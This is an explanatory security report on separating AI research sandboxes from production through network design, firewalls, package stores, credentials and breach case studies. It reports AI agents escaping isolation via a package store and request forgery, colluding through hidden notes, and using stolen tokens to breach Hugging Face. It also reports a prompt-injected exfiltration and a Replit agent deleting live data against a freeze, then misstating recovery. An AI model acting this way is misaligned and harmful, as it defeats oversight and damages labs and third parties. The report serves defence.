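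This is a limit of METR's platform, since cloud providers routinely pass a whole GPU through to a virtual machine. The driver then runs in the guest kernel, so a flaw in it exposes only that guest, and hardware on the host restricts which memory the GPU can access. The guest can still attack the GPU's firmware, so the provider has to reset the device properly before the next customer uses it. Dividing one GPU among several sandboxes is riskier, because the GPU and its driver must then keep the sandboxes' memory separate.

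Most agents that write code, including Amazon's, do not need a GPU in the sandbox. The difficulty arises with AI research tasks, such as training a small model, which labs increasingly give to agents.

By default, all pods in a Kubernetes cluster can communicate with each other, and their traffic is unencrypted. Administrators can write network policies to restrict this, but the policies have no effect if the cluster's network plugin does not support them, so a lab could write careful rules and still be unprotected.

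Training clusters usually have a second, faster network, such as InfiniBand. Its network cards can write directly into another machine's memory, a technique called remote direct memory access. That traffic bypasses the kernel, so the policies the kernel enforces do not apply to it. Administrators have to partition the network in its switches and cards instead. The simplest precaution is never to connect a sandbox to this network.

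The training software itself shows most clearly why these precautions are needed. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has features for coordinating a job across many machines. PyTorch's *Security Policy* says that, for speed, these features have no permission checks or encryption. They "accept connections from anywhere" and run whatever work arrives, so anyone who can reach the job over the network can run code with the permissions of the person who started it. The PyTorch project does not treat this as a vulnerability. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* lists a reported way to run code through one such feature as a non-issue, because PyTorch's documentation says the feature is for internal communication only.

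According to Ray's *Security*, the framework, which distributes work across machines, also relies on a safe network and trusted code, and does not isolate jobs in the same cluster from one another. Its developers recommend a separate cluster for each workload that needs isolation. Until late 2025, the open-source version had no authentication on its dashboard or programming interface, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*.

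Ray has since added a token that every machine and user must present. Version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. The token keeps out a stranger who has only found the port. It probably does little to isolate jobs from each other, because the whole cluster shares one token, which never expires and by default is stored unencrypted in a file on each machine.

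For a sandbox on a training cluster, network access can matter more than the choice of kernel. An agent in a flawless microVM doesn't need to escape if it can reach the trainer over the network, because the trainer will run the agent's code and has the weights. Reinforcement learning makes it easy to allow such a connection by mistake. In the *LEGO-RL* design, for instance, the sandbox has to reach an inference server. That server may run vLLM, a program for serving models, which uses PyTorch's distributed features even on a single machine. vLLM's developers warn that these features can open insecure services on every network interface the machine has. The sandbox needs only the port for model calls, so a rule that lets it reach the whole server may expose such a service. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends strict network policies together with a microVM or a second kernel for clusters whose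 tenants run untrusted code.

### Choosing a sandbox for a test

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released a scheme for choosing how to isolate a model. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation covers how hard it is for the model to escape to the host machine or damage it, and network isolation covers which other systems the model can reach. Strength on one axis is a poor guide to strength on the others, so a team has to choose each separately.

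The toolkit adds three kinds of sandbox to Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running tests. The simplest uses Docker Compose, which starts a group of containers on one machine. The second uses Kubernetes for larger and more complex environments. The third uses Proxmox, a system for managing virtual machines, and AISI intends it for high-risk tests. In all three, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. AISI noted that an agent might one day attack Inspect through the text it sends back, and said it was considering defences. METR, whose platform builds on Inspect, does not allow Inspect's option to run commands without a sandbox, because those commands would have access to the credentials of the program running the test.

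A coding test might ask an agent to fix a bug in a public software project. On the tooling axis, the agent needs a shell and Python. It doesn't need a browser or the model provider's web search, which runs on the provider's machines, outside the sandbox's network rules. On the host axis, gVisor on Kubernetes is a sensible choice. The task gives the agent no reason to attack a kernel, but a lab may run thousands of copies beside other people's work, and gVisor can take and release memory as each copy needs it. The agent can run without network access if the researchers install every package beforehand. If they can't, METR's guide shows a configuration that permits only the two addresses that serve Python packages, though every permitted address gives the agent another service to misuse.

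A hacking test needs different settings because the agent has real attack tools, often has no safety filters, and is practising the skills that an escape requires. The agent should run in a virtual machine, with its simulated targets in separate ones, on hardware that carries nothing valuable. Its network should contain only the targets, and the attack tools should already be installed so that the agent doesn't need to download them.

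AISI's own hacking test in July 2026 followed only part of that approach. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in virtual machines, with the filters off and internet access deliberately left open, partly so that agents could download tools. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but in 10 runs agents used the internet access AISI had given them to take unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

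## Why can a workload without internet access still reach the internet?

Unlike AISI, OpenAI gave its agents no direct internet access in July 2026, but they got online through their package store. A firewall controls which connections a workload may open but not what the system at the other end does next, which makes a research network hard to isolate.

### Closing a network

Engineers usually start by putting research machines on a separate network with no direct route to production. Traffic between the two networks then has to pass through a gateway, a machine or cloud service that forwards some connections and refuses others.

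The next safeguard is a firewall that blocks outgoing traffic by default. Many office networks stop strangers from connecting in but let staff connect out to almost anything, which is risky with agents. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a buried instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did it in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from Claude's own user, a filter watching for odd behaviour had nothing unusual to detect. A firewall that blocks connections to unknown destinations would still have stopped the transfer.

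The lab then lists the destinations it will allow. Firewalls mostly work with numeric addresses, and one cloud address can serve thousands of websites, so labs often route web requests through a proxy, a relay that checks each site's name against the list. Settings inside the sandbox direct programs to the proxy, but an agent can ignore them, so the firewall has to block everything sent anywhere other than the proxy, including name lookups. A lookup can travel to a server run by whoever owns the name, so data can leave inside the name. If the proxy does the lookups, engineers can switch them off in the sandbox.

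The cloud provider runs some of the services a workload needs, such as the storage that holds model weights, and these services normally have public addresses. A private link gives such a service an address inside the lab's own network. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used private links extensively, where providers offered them, to keep its list of approved internet destinations short. Traffic over the link avoids the public internet, but the service it connects to may itself be connected to the internet.

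Data can leak even through a destination the lab owns. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included them. An outsider showed that a malicious file in a user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account, and the proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since it permits everything the destination can do. Its new proxy accepts only the session token issued to Cowork's virtual machine.

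### Packages and web pages

Labs could avoid much of this by allowing no destinations, but agents need software. An agent repairing a Python project may need dozens of libraries, in versions nobody predicted, and other tasks involve looking things up. Blocked access can also make a task impossible. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI training task referred an agent to files on Google Drive, but the agent's network blocked Google Drive. The agent tried to get the files by attacking the package store.

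A package store is a compromise between full internet access and none. The sandbox requests a library from the store, which sends its own copy if it has one. Otherwise the store downloads the library from a public registry, saves it and passes it on. OpenAI says that using one reduces containers' direct contact with the outside and makes installation more reliable. A web cache does a similar job for web pages, under rules that the lab sets centrally.

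Both are programs that connect to the internet at the sandbox's request, so what the sandbox can reach depends on which requests they forward. On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's agents used its web cache to both read from and write to Hugging Face, using access tokens that other people had publicly exposed. They installed a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service and sent a Google search through it. Restricting which sites the cache may contact does little if a permitted site can fetch pages from sites that are not permitted.

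### Six systems and eight links

Suppose a lab has a sandbox, a package store, a web cache, a cluster control plane and a production database. The table shows connections among these systems and the internet. An arrow means that a program controlling the first system can open a connection to the second, and each of these links has an ordinary reason to exist.

| Link | Why the lab has it | What to do with it |
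|---|---|---|
| Sandbox → internet | Agents download tools and read pages | Remove |
| Sandbox → package store | Agents install software | Keep, for downloads only |
| Sandbox → web cache | Agents read approved pages | Keep, for reading only |
| Sandbox → control plane | The cluster allows it by default | Remove |
| Package store → internet | The store fetches packages it lacks | Remove, and deliver packages another way |
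| Package store → control plane | The store runs on the same cluster | Remove |
| Web cache → internet | The cache fetches new pages | Remove, and load pages in advance |
| Control plane → production database | The cluster also runs a customer service | Remove, and give production its own cluster |

Suppose the lab removes only the first link. The sandbox then has no direct internet access, but there is still a path from it to every other system. Two paths lead to the internet, one through the store and one through the cache. Two more lead to the database, one through the control plane and one through the store and then the control plane.

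At least three more links must be cut, because the paths sandbox → store → internet, sandbox → cache → internet and sandbox → control plane → database have no link in common. Cutting the sandbox's three remaining links would be enough, but the agent could then no longer get packages or pages. Cutting the links from the store and the cache to the internet, and from the control plane to the database, also closes all four paths but lets the agent keep using the store and the cache.

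The table also removes the two links into the control plane, because software that manages a cluster can often create new network connections. An intruder who controls that software may be able to restore a link that the lab removed. OpenAI's agents did something similar on 19 July 2026, when they used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which accept internet traffic, in the company's cloud environment.

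To supply the store with packages, a lab can use a separate importer that neither the sandbox nor the store can contact. The importer downloads approved packages, checks them and writes them into the store. Someone then has to predict what agents will need, and the web cache can serve only the pages it already holds. A lab that finds this too restrictive can let the store contact only the registries whose packages it serves, as GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends. This is less secure, because strangers can publish packages to public registries, and an attacker can use such a package to deliver a malicious file to the store.

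To follow a path on the graph, the agent still needs a flaw or a usable credential at each system along the way. But GitLab advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet. Some software, including PyTorch and Ray, relies on the network around it being safe. GitLab has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for running untrusted code, but the graph independently supports its advice.

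### Requests made on someone else's behalf

An agent can sometimes use the store's connection without taking over the store. Many services fetch an address that a user supplies, for example to preview a link or import a file. If the service does not check the address properly, the user can make it contact a system the user cannot reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The request reaches every firewall on the way, and the destination, as traffic from the service.

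Besides the internet, the service may be able to reach internal systems that trust it, or its own administration pages, which often accept connections from the same machine without further checks. In June 2026, one request made OpenAI's package store contact itself and return its version number to the agent. That was harmless, but it showed that the agent could reach an interface meant for the store's own use.

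Developers can prevent a lot of this by having the service choose from a fixed set of sources and check where any redirect leads. Administrators can also block functions that ordinary clients never need. GitLab points out that a program installing packages has no reason to call the store's administration or token-renewal functions. Neither measure is enough if an attacker finds an unknown flaw and runs code on the store itself, as OpenAI's agents eventually did. The attacker can then ignore the store's own checks, and only a control outside the store can limit where its traffic goes.

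### A second firewall

In practice, a lab blocks most network links with rules instead of removing them, so a link works again if its rule fails. If an agent escapes its container and the rules attached to it, a second firewall at the edge of the cluster, on equipment that the host cannot reconfigure, still blocks the direct route to the internet.

A second network control adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each control has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that lets a given connection through. If the mistakes are independent, both controls fail together once in 10,000 cases. If one engineer configures both from the same faulty template, or one stolen account can edit both, they fail together in closer to one case in 100. OpenAI's new rules therefore call for independent controls at the sandbox and in the cluster's infrastructure.

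Two firewalls can still fail together if both allow all traffic from the package store. On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The company's outbound controls blocked the direct connection, so the agent went through the package store instead. The second firewall, at the edge of the cluster, therefore has to restrict the store's traffic as well as the sandbox's. If it lets the store contact only two package registries, it will block a forged request for any other site, even after the store has accepted the request.

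### Limiting how fast data can leave

A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold its weights. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights file divided by the permitted rate.

| What leaves | At 10 megabytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of weights | About 28 hours | About 11.6 days |
| Beam's weights, about 500 gigabytes | About 14 hours | About 5.8 days |
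| A 731-megabyte file | 73 seconds | About 12 minutes |
| A 16-megabyte file | Under 2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| A password or access token | At once | At once |

The two smaller files are the sizes of private test data that OpenAI's agents took during the July incident.

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It called them preliminary and said it expected to lower the rates over time until stealing weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed only that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It gave no figure for the rate in either the announcement or the risk report. According to Anthropic's fuller report from May 2025, the work also helped by making the company find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

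A cap on the rate of outbound data slows a theft of model weights but doesn't prevent it, so its value depends on how quickly the lab notices. OpenAI's agents regained internet access early on 8 July 2026, and the alert that led the company to them came on 19 July, about eleven and a half days later. At 1 megabyte a second, almost a terabyte could be moved in that time. Nobody has reported that those agents took weights, but a lab could realistically take that long to notice a theft, and a cap of 1 megabyte a second would barely protect the weights until then.

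The cap has to apply to all exits together, because ten routes at 1 megabyte a second add up to 10 megabytes a second. A thief can also shrink the weights by storing each one less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat worse. At half a byte per weight, Beam's weights would take up about 250 gigabytes and could leave in under three days at 1 megabyte a second. A tight cap need not interfere with a group of machines that only sends out text, because 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) every second, at four bytes each. The lab's own transfers of weights need an exception, and Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its controls among the work still to do.

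Bandwidth limits do very little to stop an agent from attacking other people's systems, because commands are short. They also do nothing to prevent misuse of a model through its normal interface. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models without bioweapon filters between May 2025 and April 2026. Any of them could have sought dangerous advice without stealing a file. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Anthropic's security standard aims to withstand corporate espionage teams, and a critical online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If so, some of the attackers the standard covers may work for companies that run the data centres.

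### Disconnecting altogether

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls the term "underspecified", because users have to reach a model to benefit from it and administrators have to reach the machines to manage them. OpenAI preferred flexible isolation that would let AI systems work offline when the task allowed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure by July 2025.

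In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but on 19 October it said that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run models for use in isolated environments in the near future. The design in Anthropic's *Previous goals* still includes "green lines" for limited remote connections. Each line is another link on the graph, so its safety depends partly on what the machine at the other end can reach.

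## How do credentials carry someone from a test system into production?

Closing the network routes between research and production doesn't stop someone who has a valid login for both. Cloud services accept connections from staff at home and from programs in many places, so they rely mostly on credentials to identify callers. An intruder who finds a production password in a test system may therefore be able to use it from a laptop anywhere.

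### How people and programs prove who they are

People usually log in with a password. Anyone who learns the password can use it, so many services use multifactor authentication (MFA), which also requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key or a code from a phone.

After a successful login, the service issues a token, a string of data that the browser or program attaches to every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Most are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them. A thief who copies one doesn't need the user's password or phone, because the user has already supplied both. A token can also be part of a web link. In September 2023, Microsoft (2023) disclosed that an employee contributing to open-source AI models had posted such a link on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its token gave anyone with the link excessive access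 to an internal storage account.

Programs, such as a nightly backup job, log in through service accounts, usually with a secret stored in a file or a setting. A program can't answer a prompt on a phone, so MFA rarely applies. Service accounts also tend to stay open after people stop running the program, because there is no event like an employee's departure that would normally prompt someone to close them.

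A cloud role is a set of permissions without a password of its own. Each role lists the accounts and machines that may assume it, and any of them that assumes the role receives a token that typically lasts about an hour. If a production role lists a research account, anyone who controls that account can enter production without stealing another credential.

The login service computes a signature from the token's contents and a private signing key so that other systems can recognise the token as genuine. A mail server, for example, checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not make them. The server should also check which login service issued the token, which user and system it is for, and whether it has expired. Stealing the private key gives a thief more access than stealing one person's password, because the thief can write a token for any user whose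 tokens the key can sign, with any expiry date, without contacting the login service.

### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

The basic protection is to give people who work on both sides two accounts with different passwords, and to keep research accounts out of production roles. Credentials stolen from the research side then give only research access. This works less well if people store both passwords in the same place. Programs need separate accounts too. If many workloads share a credential, as OpenAI's test workloads did in July 2026, the lab can't easily tell them apart in its logs or cut one off without stopping the rest.

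Labs can also make credentials expire sooner. A credential stolen at a random moment stays valid for another half of its lifetime on average, which is about 15 days for a key replaced monthly and half an hour for a token that lasts an hour. An agent can still run hundreds of commands in half an hour, and an intruder who remains on the machine can copy the next token.

*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacks, recommends two token designs that address risks that remain even when tokens expire quickly. A bound token works only for a particular request or network session, so a copy is useless elsewhere. With stateful tokens, the login service records every token it issues in a database and rejects any that isn't there, which defeats forgeries even if the thief has the signing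 key. Google rebuilt its login system to use stateful tokens wherever possible after hackers attacked login systems in 2009. The Board acknowledges that stateful tokens don't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

Just-in-time access replaces standing access, which Anthropic has been cutting, with temporary access granted on request. An engineer who needs to repair a production database asks for access to it, a colleague or an automatic rule approves the request, and the permission expires after a set time. An engineer who needs production access for two hours a week would hold the permission for about 1.2 per cent of the week. An intruder who already controls that engineer's laptop can wait for those two hours, but has to stay undetected until then.

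A secrets manager stores passwords and keys in encrypted form, releases them to approved people and programs, and logs each release. The usual alternative is to paste these secrets into source code, where anyone who can read the code can read them and old versions preserve them after someone deletes them. But a program needs a credential to open the secrets manager, and that credential becomes the main target for theft. Cloud providers reduce this problem by confirming the identity of the machine making the request.

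Signed releases protect production from code that only one person has seen. After a second person approves a change, the build system produces the program and signs it, and production servers run only programs with a valid signature. Someone who steals one developer's password can then propose malicious code but can't run it in production without another person's approval. Administrators of the build system can usually bypass these checks, so their accounts need at least as much protection as production.

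### Midnight Blizzard and the old test app

In November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into a test account at Microsoft, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft: Legacy account hacked by Russian APT had no MFA*. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), named after the company's term for the group, describes how. The hackers tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid a lockout, and sent the attempts through home internet connections to look like ordinary users. One password worked on the test account, which was old and didn't have multifactor authentication (MFA).

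The account belonged to a test tenant. In Microsoft's cloud, a tenant is a self-contained directory of accounts, apps and permissions, and the company's corporate email was in a different one. But the test tenant contained an old test app with elevated access to the corporate environment. The app used OAuth, a standard that lets an app get tokens to access people's data without knowing their passwords.

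An app in Microsoft's cloud has a home tenant, where administrators manage its secrets, and it can also hold permissions in other tenants. Anyone who can add a secret to the app in its home tenant can therefore log in as the app wherever it has permissions. Microsoft wrote only that the hackers had compromised the app. Robbins (2024), in *Microsoft Breach*, interprets this to mean that the hackers added a new credential to the app, which would explain how control of a test tenant gave them access to the corporate one.

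The hackers then created more apps, and a new user account in the corporate environment to consent to them. They used the old test app to grant the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which allows access to mailboxes. With that role, they read the email of Microsoft employees, including senior leaders. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft later disclosed that the group had also reached some source code repositories and internal systems.

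The exposed mailboxes belonged to Microsoft's staff, not its customers. The incident still shows that a separate tenant gives little protection if an app inside it has powerful permissions outside it.

Microsoft said its current policies would require MFA if the same team set up the test tenant again. MFA would probably have stopped the password guessing, but the app would have kept its permissions, and anyone who got in another way could still have used them. Microsoft gave its customers more useful advice, which was to check the privileges of every account and app, especially those no longer in use, and to limit apps to the mailboxes they need. A lab could do the same by starting from production and listing every outside identity that has access to it.

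### Storm-0558 and the 2016 signing key

Microsoft's production environment had many of the recommended protections when a signing key went missing from it. *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (Microsoft, 2023) describes dedicated accounts, secured workstations, hardware tokens for MFA and access on request. Employees could not use email or browse the web from the production environment. Company policy was to keep keys there because employees could do both on the corporate network.

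In May 2023, a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using one of those keys to forge tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 individual accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June through a custom alert based on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra.

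Two failures made the key much more powerful than it should have been. Microsoft created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced its keys for consumer accounts by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no alert for old keys that were still active.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. In 2018, Microsoft started publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one shared list. Microsoft's software library checked that a token had a valid signature, but not that the key was the right one for that kind of account. The mail system's developers assumed that the library checked both. After they adopted the shared list in 2022, business mailboxes accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

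How the hackers obtained the key is still unknown. In September 2023, Microsoft reported that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory, that contained the key. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable route, although it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

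On 12 March 2024, Microsoft corrected this account. It had found no crash dump containing the key. It also no longer said that moving such a dump out of production was consistent with its standard debugging process, only that its rules at the time had not prohibited it. Its leading hypothesis was still that someone's mistake had let the key out of the signing environment and that the hackers had found it in a debugging environment.

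The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had told the Board in November 2023 that the September account was wrong, but corrected it publicly only four months later, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, without establishing how or when the key was stolen.

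The Storm-0558 case is therefore uncertain evidence that attackers can use development access to reach production. If Microsoft's hypothesis is right, the key left production for a less protected debugging system, where the hackers found it and used it to get into production. AI labs also need to take crash reports and logs out of production to fix faults, so the route is worth closing even if Storm-0558 used another. The failure of the boundary between consumer and business accounts is well established, however, and was caused by one missing check in a library.

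The compromised engineer had joined through Microsoft's 2020 purchase of Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company. Microsoft told the Board that it believes the hackers had infected the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the hackers copied a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, from the device and used it to enter the corporate network.

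Microsoft revoked the stolen key, replaced its other signing keys, and changed its libraries to check the account type automatically. It now prohibits staff from taking crash dumps of this kind out of production. By April 2025, Microsoft had moved the signing service for consumer accounts to virtual machines with extra hardware protection for memory. By then, one standard library was also validating 90 per cent of the tokens that Microsoft's business login service issued for the company's own apps.

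If the key did leave in 2021, replacing keys every month would have made it useless long before the attack, as long as Microsoft also stopped accepting old keys. Stateful tokens would have helped however and whenever the hackers got the key, because Microsoft's systems would have had no record of issuing the forged tokens and could have rejected them.

### LastPass and the keys to its backup

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps customers' logins in an encrypted vault that opens with a master password. In 2022, an intruder stole a backup of the company's production database. The fullest public account is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £1,228,283.

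LastPass's development environment contained no customers' personal data. Production ran in the company's own data centres, with backups in Amazon's cloud storage, and reading a backup required three keys.

| Key | Where LastPass kept it | How the intruder got it |
|---|---|---|
| The storage key, which decrypted the backup | In a source code repository, itself encrypted | From the development environment |
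| The key that decrypted the storage key | In the work vaults of four senior employees | From one engineer's vault |
| The Amazon access key, which opened the storage account | Outside the source code, with a copy in the engineer's vault | From the same vault |

The intruder first took over a LastPass software developer's laptop. After the developer logged in and completed MFA, the intruder used that session to enter the development environment and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. On 11 August 2022, the developer's account triggered an alert by trying to run commands it did not have permission to run. LastPass destroyed and rebuilt the environment over six weeks. It also replaced the unencrypted credentials in the stolen code and, between 16 and 18 August, the Amazon access keys. The company believed the storage key was safe because the intruder had only an encrypted copy.

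On 12 August, someone broke into the home computer of a senior engineer through a known flaw in Plex, a media program the engineer used privately. The intruder installed a keylogger that captured the engineer's master password, then got past MFA with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted. The engineer had linked a personal LastPass account to the work account, as was common at the company, so the same password opened both. On 20 August, two days after LastPass finished replacing the Amazon keys, the intruder exported the work vault.

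The ICO has no evidence that the same person or group carried out both break-ins. Whoever carried out the second now had all three keys, and by 22 September had copied the backup, which included data on more than 1.6 million UK customers. Names, addresses and phone numbers were readable, but the passwords in customers' vaults remained encrypted with each customer's master password, which LastPass never held.

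Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert on 15 October, but the alert took 18 days to reach LastPass's security team. LastPass was separating from a sister company at the time, and nearly everyone on the list that received the alert worked for that company.

Requiring three keys gave less protection than it seemed to, because two of them were in one vault. The intruder needed two thefts, the second from a computer that LastPass did not manage. According to My TechDecisions, LastPass also stored the decryption keys in a platform that coordinated backups for both development and production. That platform was another link between the two environments, but the intruder targeted an engineer instead.

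LastPass prohibited its staff from linking personal and work accounts in May 2023. By the end of 2024, it had given all employees company-owned mobile devices, under a policy that generally bars work on personal ones. It could also have kept the storage key out of the source code and replaced it as soon as the encrypted copy was stolen. The encryption gave the company time to respond, but the company should have assumed in August that this time was limited.

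### Replit and the live database

The fourth case, which involved no theft, happened on Replit, a service on which people build apps by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying it when the agent deleted data from his app's live database, although he had asked for a freeze on changes. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025).

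Apps on Replit used a single database for development and live data, according to SaaStr, Lemkin's own site. The credential was probably the database's connection string, an address that includes a username and password. The agent needed a connection string to do its work, and the one it had gave it access to live data. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the agent and removed none of its permissions.

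Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by NDTV. He said the company had begun rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases that weekend. In Replit's current design, each app has a development database and a production database. The connection-string setting has the same name in both environments but a different value in each, so the same code connects to the development database during development and to the production database after publication. The agent can read production data through a read-only copy but can't change it.

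Replit took longer to fix older apps. Under its previous system, when a user copied an app, the copy kept the original's connection string, so two apps and their published versions could all write to one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the agent deleted Lemkin's data.

The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from the live database too. Before making changes that could destroy data, Replit warns the user, offers a trial on a copy and waits for approval, but this protection depends on the user reading the warning.

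Some users would rather not keep development and production databases separate. In a thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one complained that having two databases is annoying while an app is changing quickly. Another suggested copying the development database's address, username and password into the production settings. This takes about a minute and leaves development and production sharing one database again. The platform can't easily prevent it while users can choose which database their app connects to.

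### Clearing out old access at Microsoft

Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after the Storm-0558 attack. According to Microsoft's overview of the programme, one aim is to isolate tenants, environments and systems with "no implicit trust between them".

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the latest figures, from July 2026. By then, the company had shut down 1.4 million unused apps and stood at 98.7 per cent on its measure of how far it has isolated credentials that could cross a boundary. It had withdrawn public access from more than 732,000 resources and was extending network isolation across 1 million. Phishing-resistant MFA covered 99.97 per cent of user-device combinations.

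SecurityWeek reported that by April 2025 Microsoft had already removed 6.3 million entire tenants and restricted 4.4 million managed identities to approved network locations. Managed identities are service accounts whose secrets the cloud platform handles automatically.

These are Microsoft's own counts, and they can include only what the company has found. The number of unused apps is still informative, because nobody could track 1.4 million apps by memory or in a spreadsheet, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one. The MFA figure is less relevant to that attack than it looks, because it covers people's logins and the hackers used an app to cross between tenants. The 98.7 per cent figure is more relevant, but if it is a share of credentials, Microsoft would still not have isolated 13,000 of every million.

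Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress, after more than two and a half years of work by one of the world's richest companies. AI labs are younger and have fewer forgotten systems, but they create test accounts and temporary services very quickly. Giving each one an owner and an expiry date at the start takes much less work than searching for it later.

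### Agents that use an employee's permissions

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AI now generates 70 to 90 per cent of its code. Many coding agents run on an engineer's computer under the engineer's account. Such an agent can read the engineer's files, including stored keys, and use any service the engineer is logged in to, unless a sandbox prevents it. In Anthropic's exercise in February 2026, Claude Code could send out an employee's cloud credentials because it had access to them.

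Several of the usual protections do little in this arrangement. The engineer has already completed MFA, so the agent is in much the same position as the intruder who used the LastPass developer's session. If the engineer gets an hour of production access to repair a fault, an agent running in the next window may have it for that hour too. The logs record both under the engineer's name, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them deleted a table.

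The alternative is to give each agent its own identity. Microsoft now offers managed identities for companies' AI agents, with limited permissions and controls over when each identity begins and ends. A lab should follow least privilege and also never give an agent more access than its user has. Otherwise, a junior engineer without production access could reach production through the agent.

This takes more work than letting the agent use the engineer's login. Someone has to decide which permissions each task needs, and an agent with too few will stop halfway through. Engineers in a hurry will be tempted to lend it their own access, much as Replit's users were tempted to reconnect their databases. The stakes are higher at a large company, where one bad release can affect millions of customers, as Fortune points out in discussing Amazon's trouble with AI-assisted coding.

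Separate identities also complicate the rule that a second person must approve a release. If an agent submits a change under its own name and the engineer who gave it the task approves the change, the system records an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. To ensure that a second person reviews the change, a lab has to count that engineer as the author and require approval from somebody else.

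## What happened when OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026?

Many of the agents that OpenAI trained and tested in the first half of 2026 shared a single login to an internal package store. Between April and July they used the store to leave each other messages, to reach the internet and finally to break into Hugging Face's production systems. The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Hugging Face published two accounts in July, the first before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents were trying to do. A researcher from the safety group Redwood Research also worked on it.

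### A store that every run could reach

OpenAI set network access separately for each run's container, so some tasks had no tools or internet, while others had a limited browser or could install packages. The package store was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. Most agents were supposed to work alone. OpenAI does train models to delegate work to other agents, using a tool that it turns on for that purpose.

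In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". That was roughly true of direct connections, but a great many runs could reach the same internet-connected Artifactory store, which kept files from one run to the next. As METR points out, Artifactory does not isolate one user's activity from another's, so agents could see which packages others had fetched even before any of them left a message.

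### Notes between agents

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the store on 20 April. The first message followed on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not get, reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note in the store asking for a copy. The next day, other agents came across such notes and began writing their own. The shared login let each agent write files that the others could read, so they did not need a software flaw to do this.

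On 26 May, agents first used request forgery to get online through the store, relying partly on tips from the notes. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board and did not understand what the communication meant.

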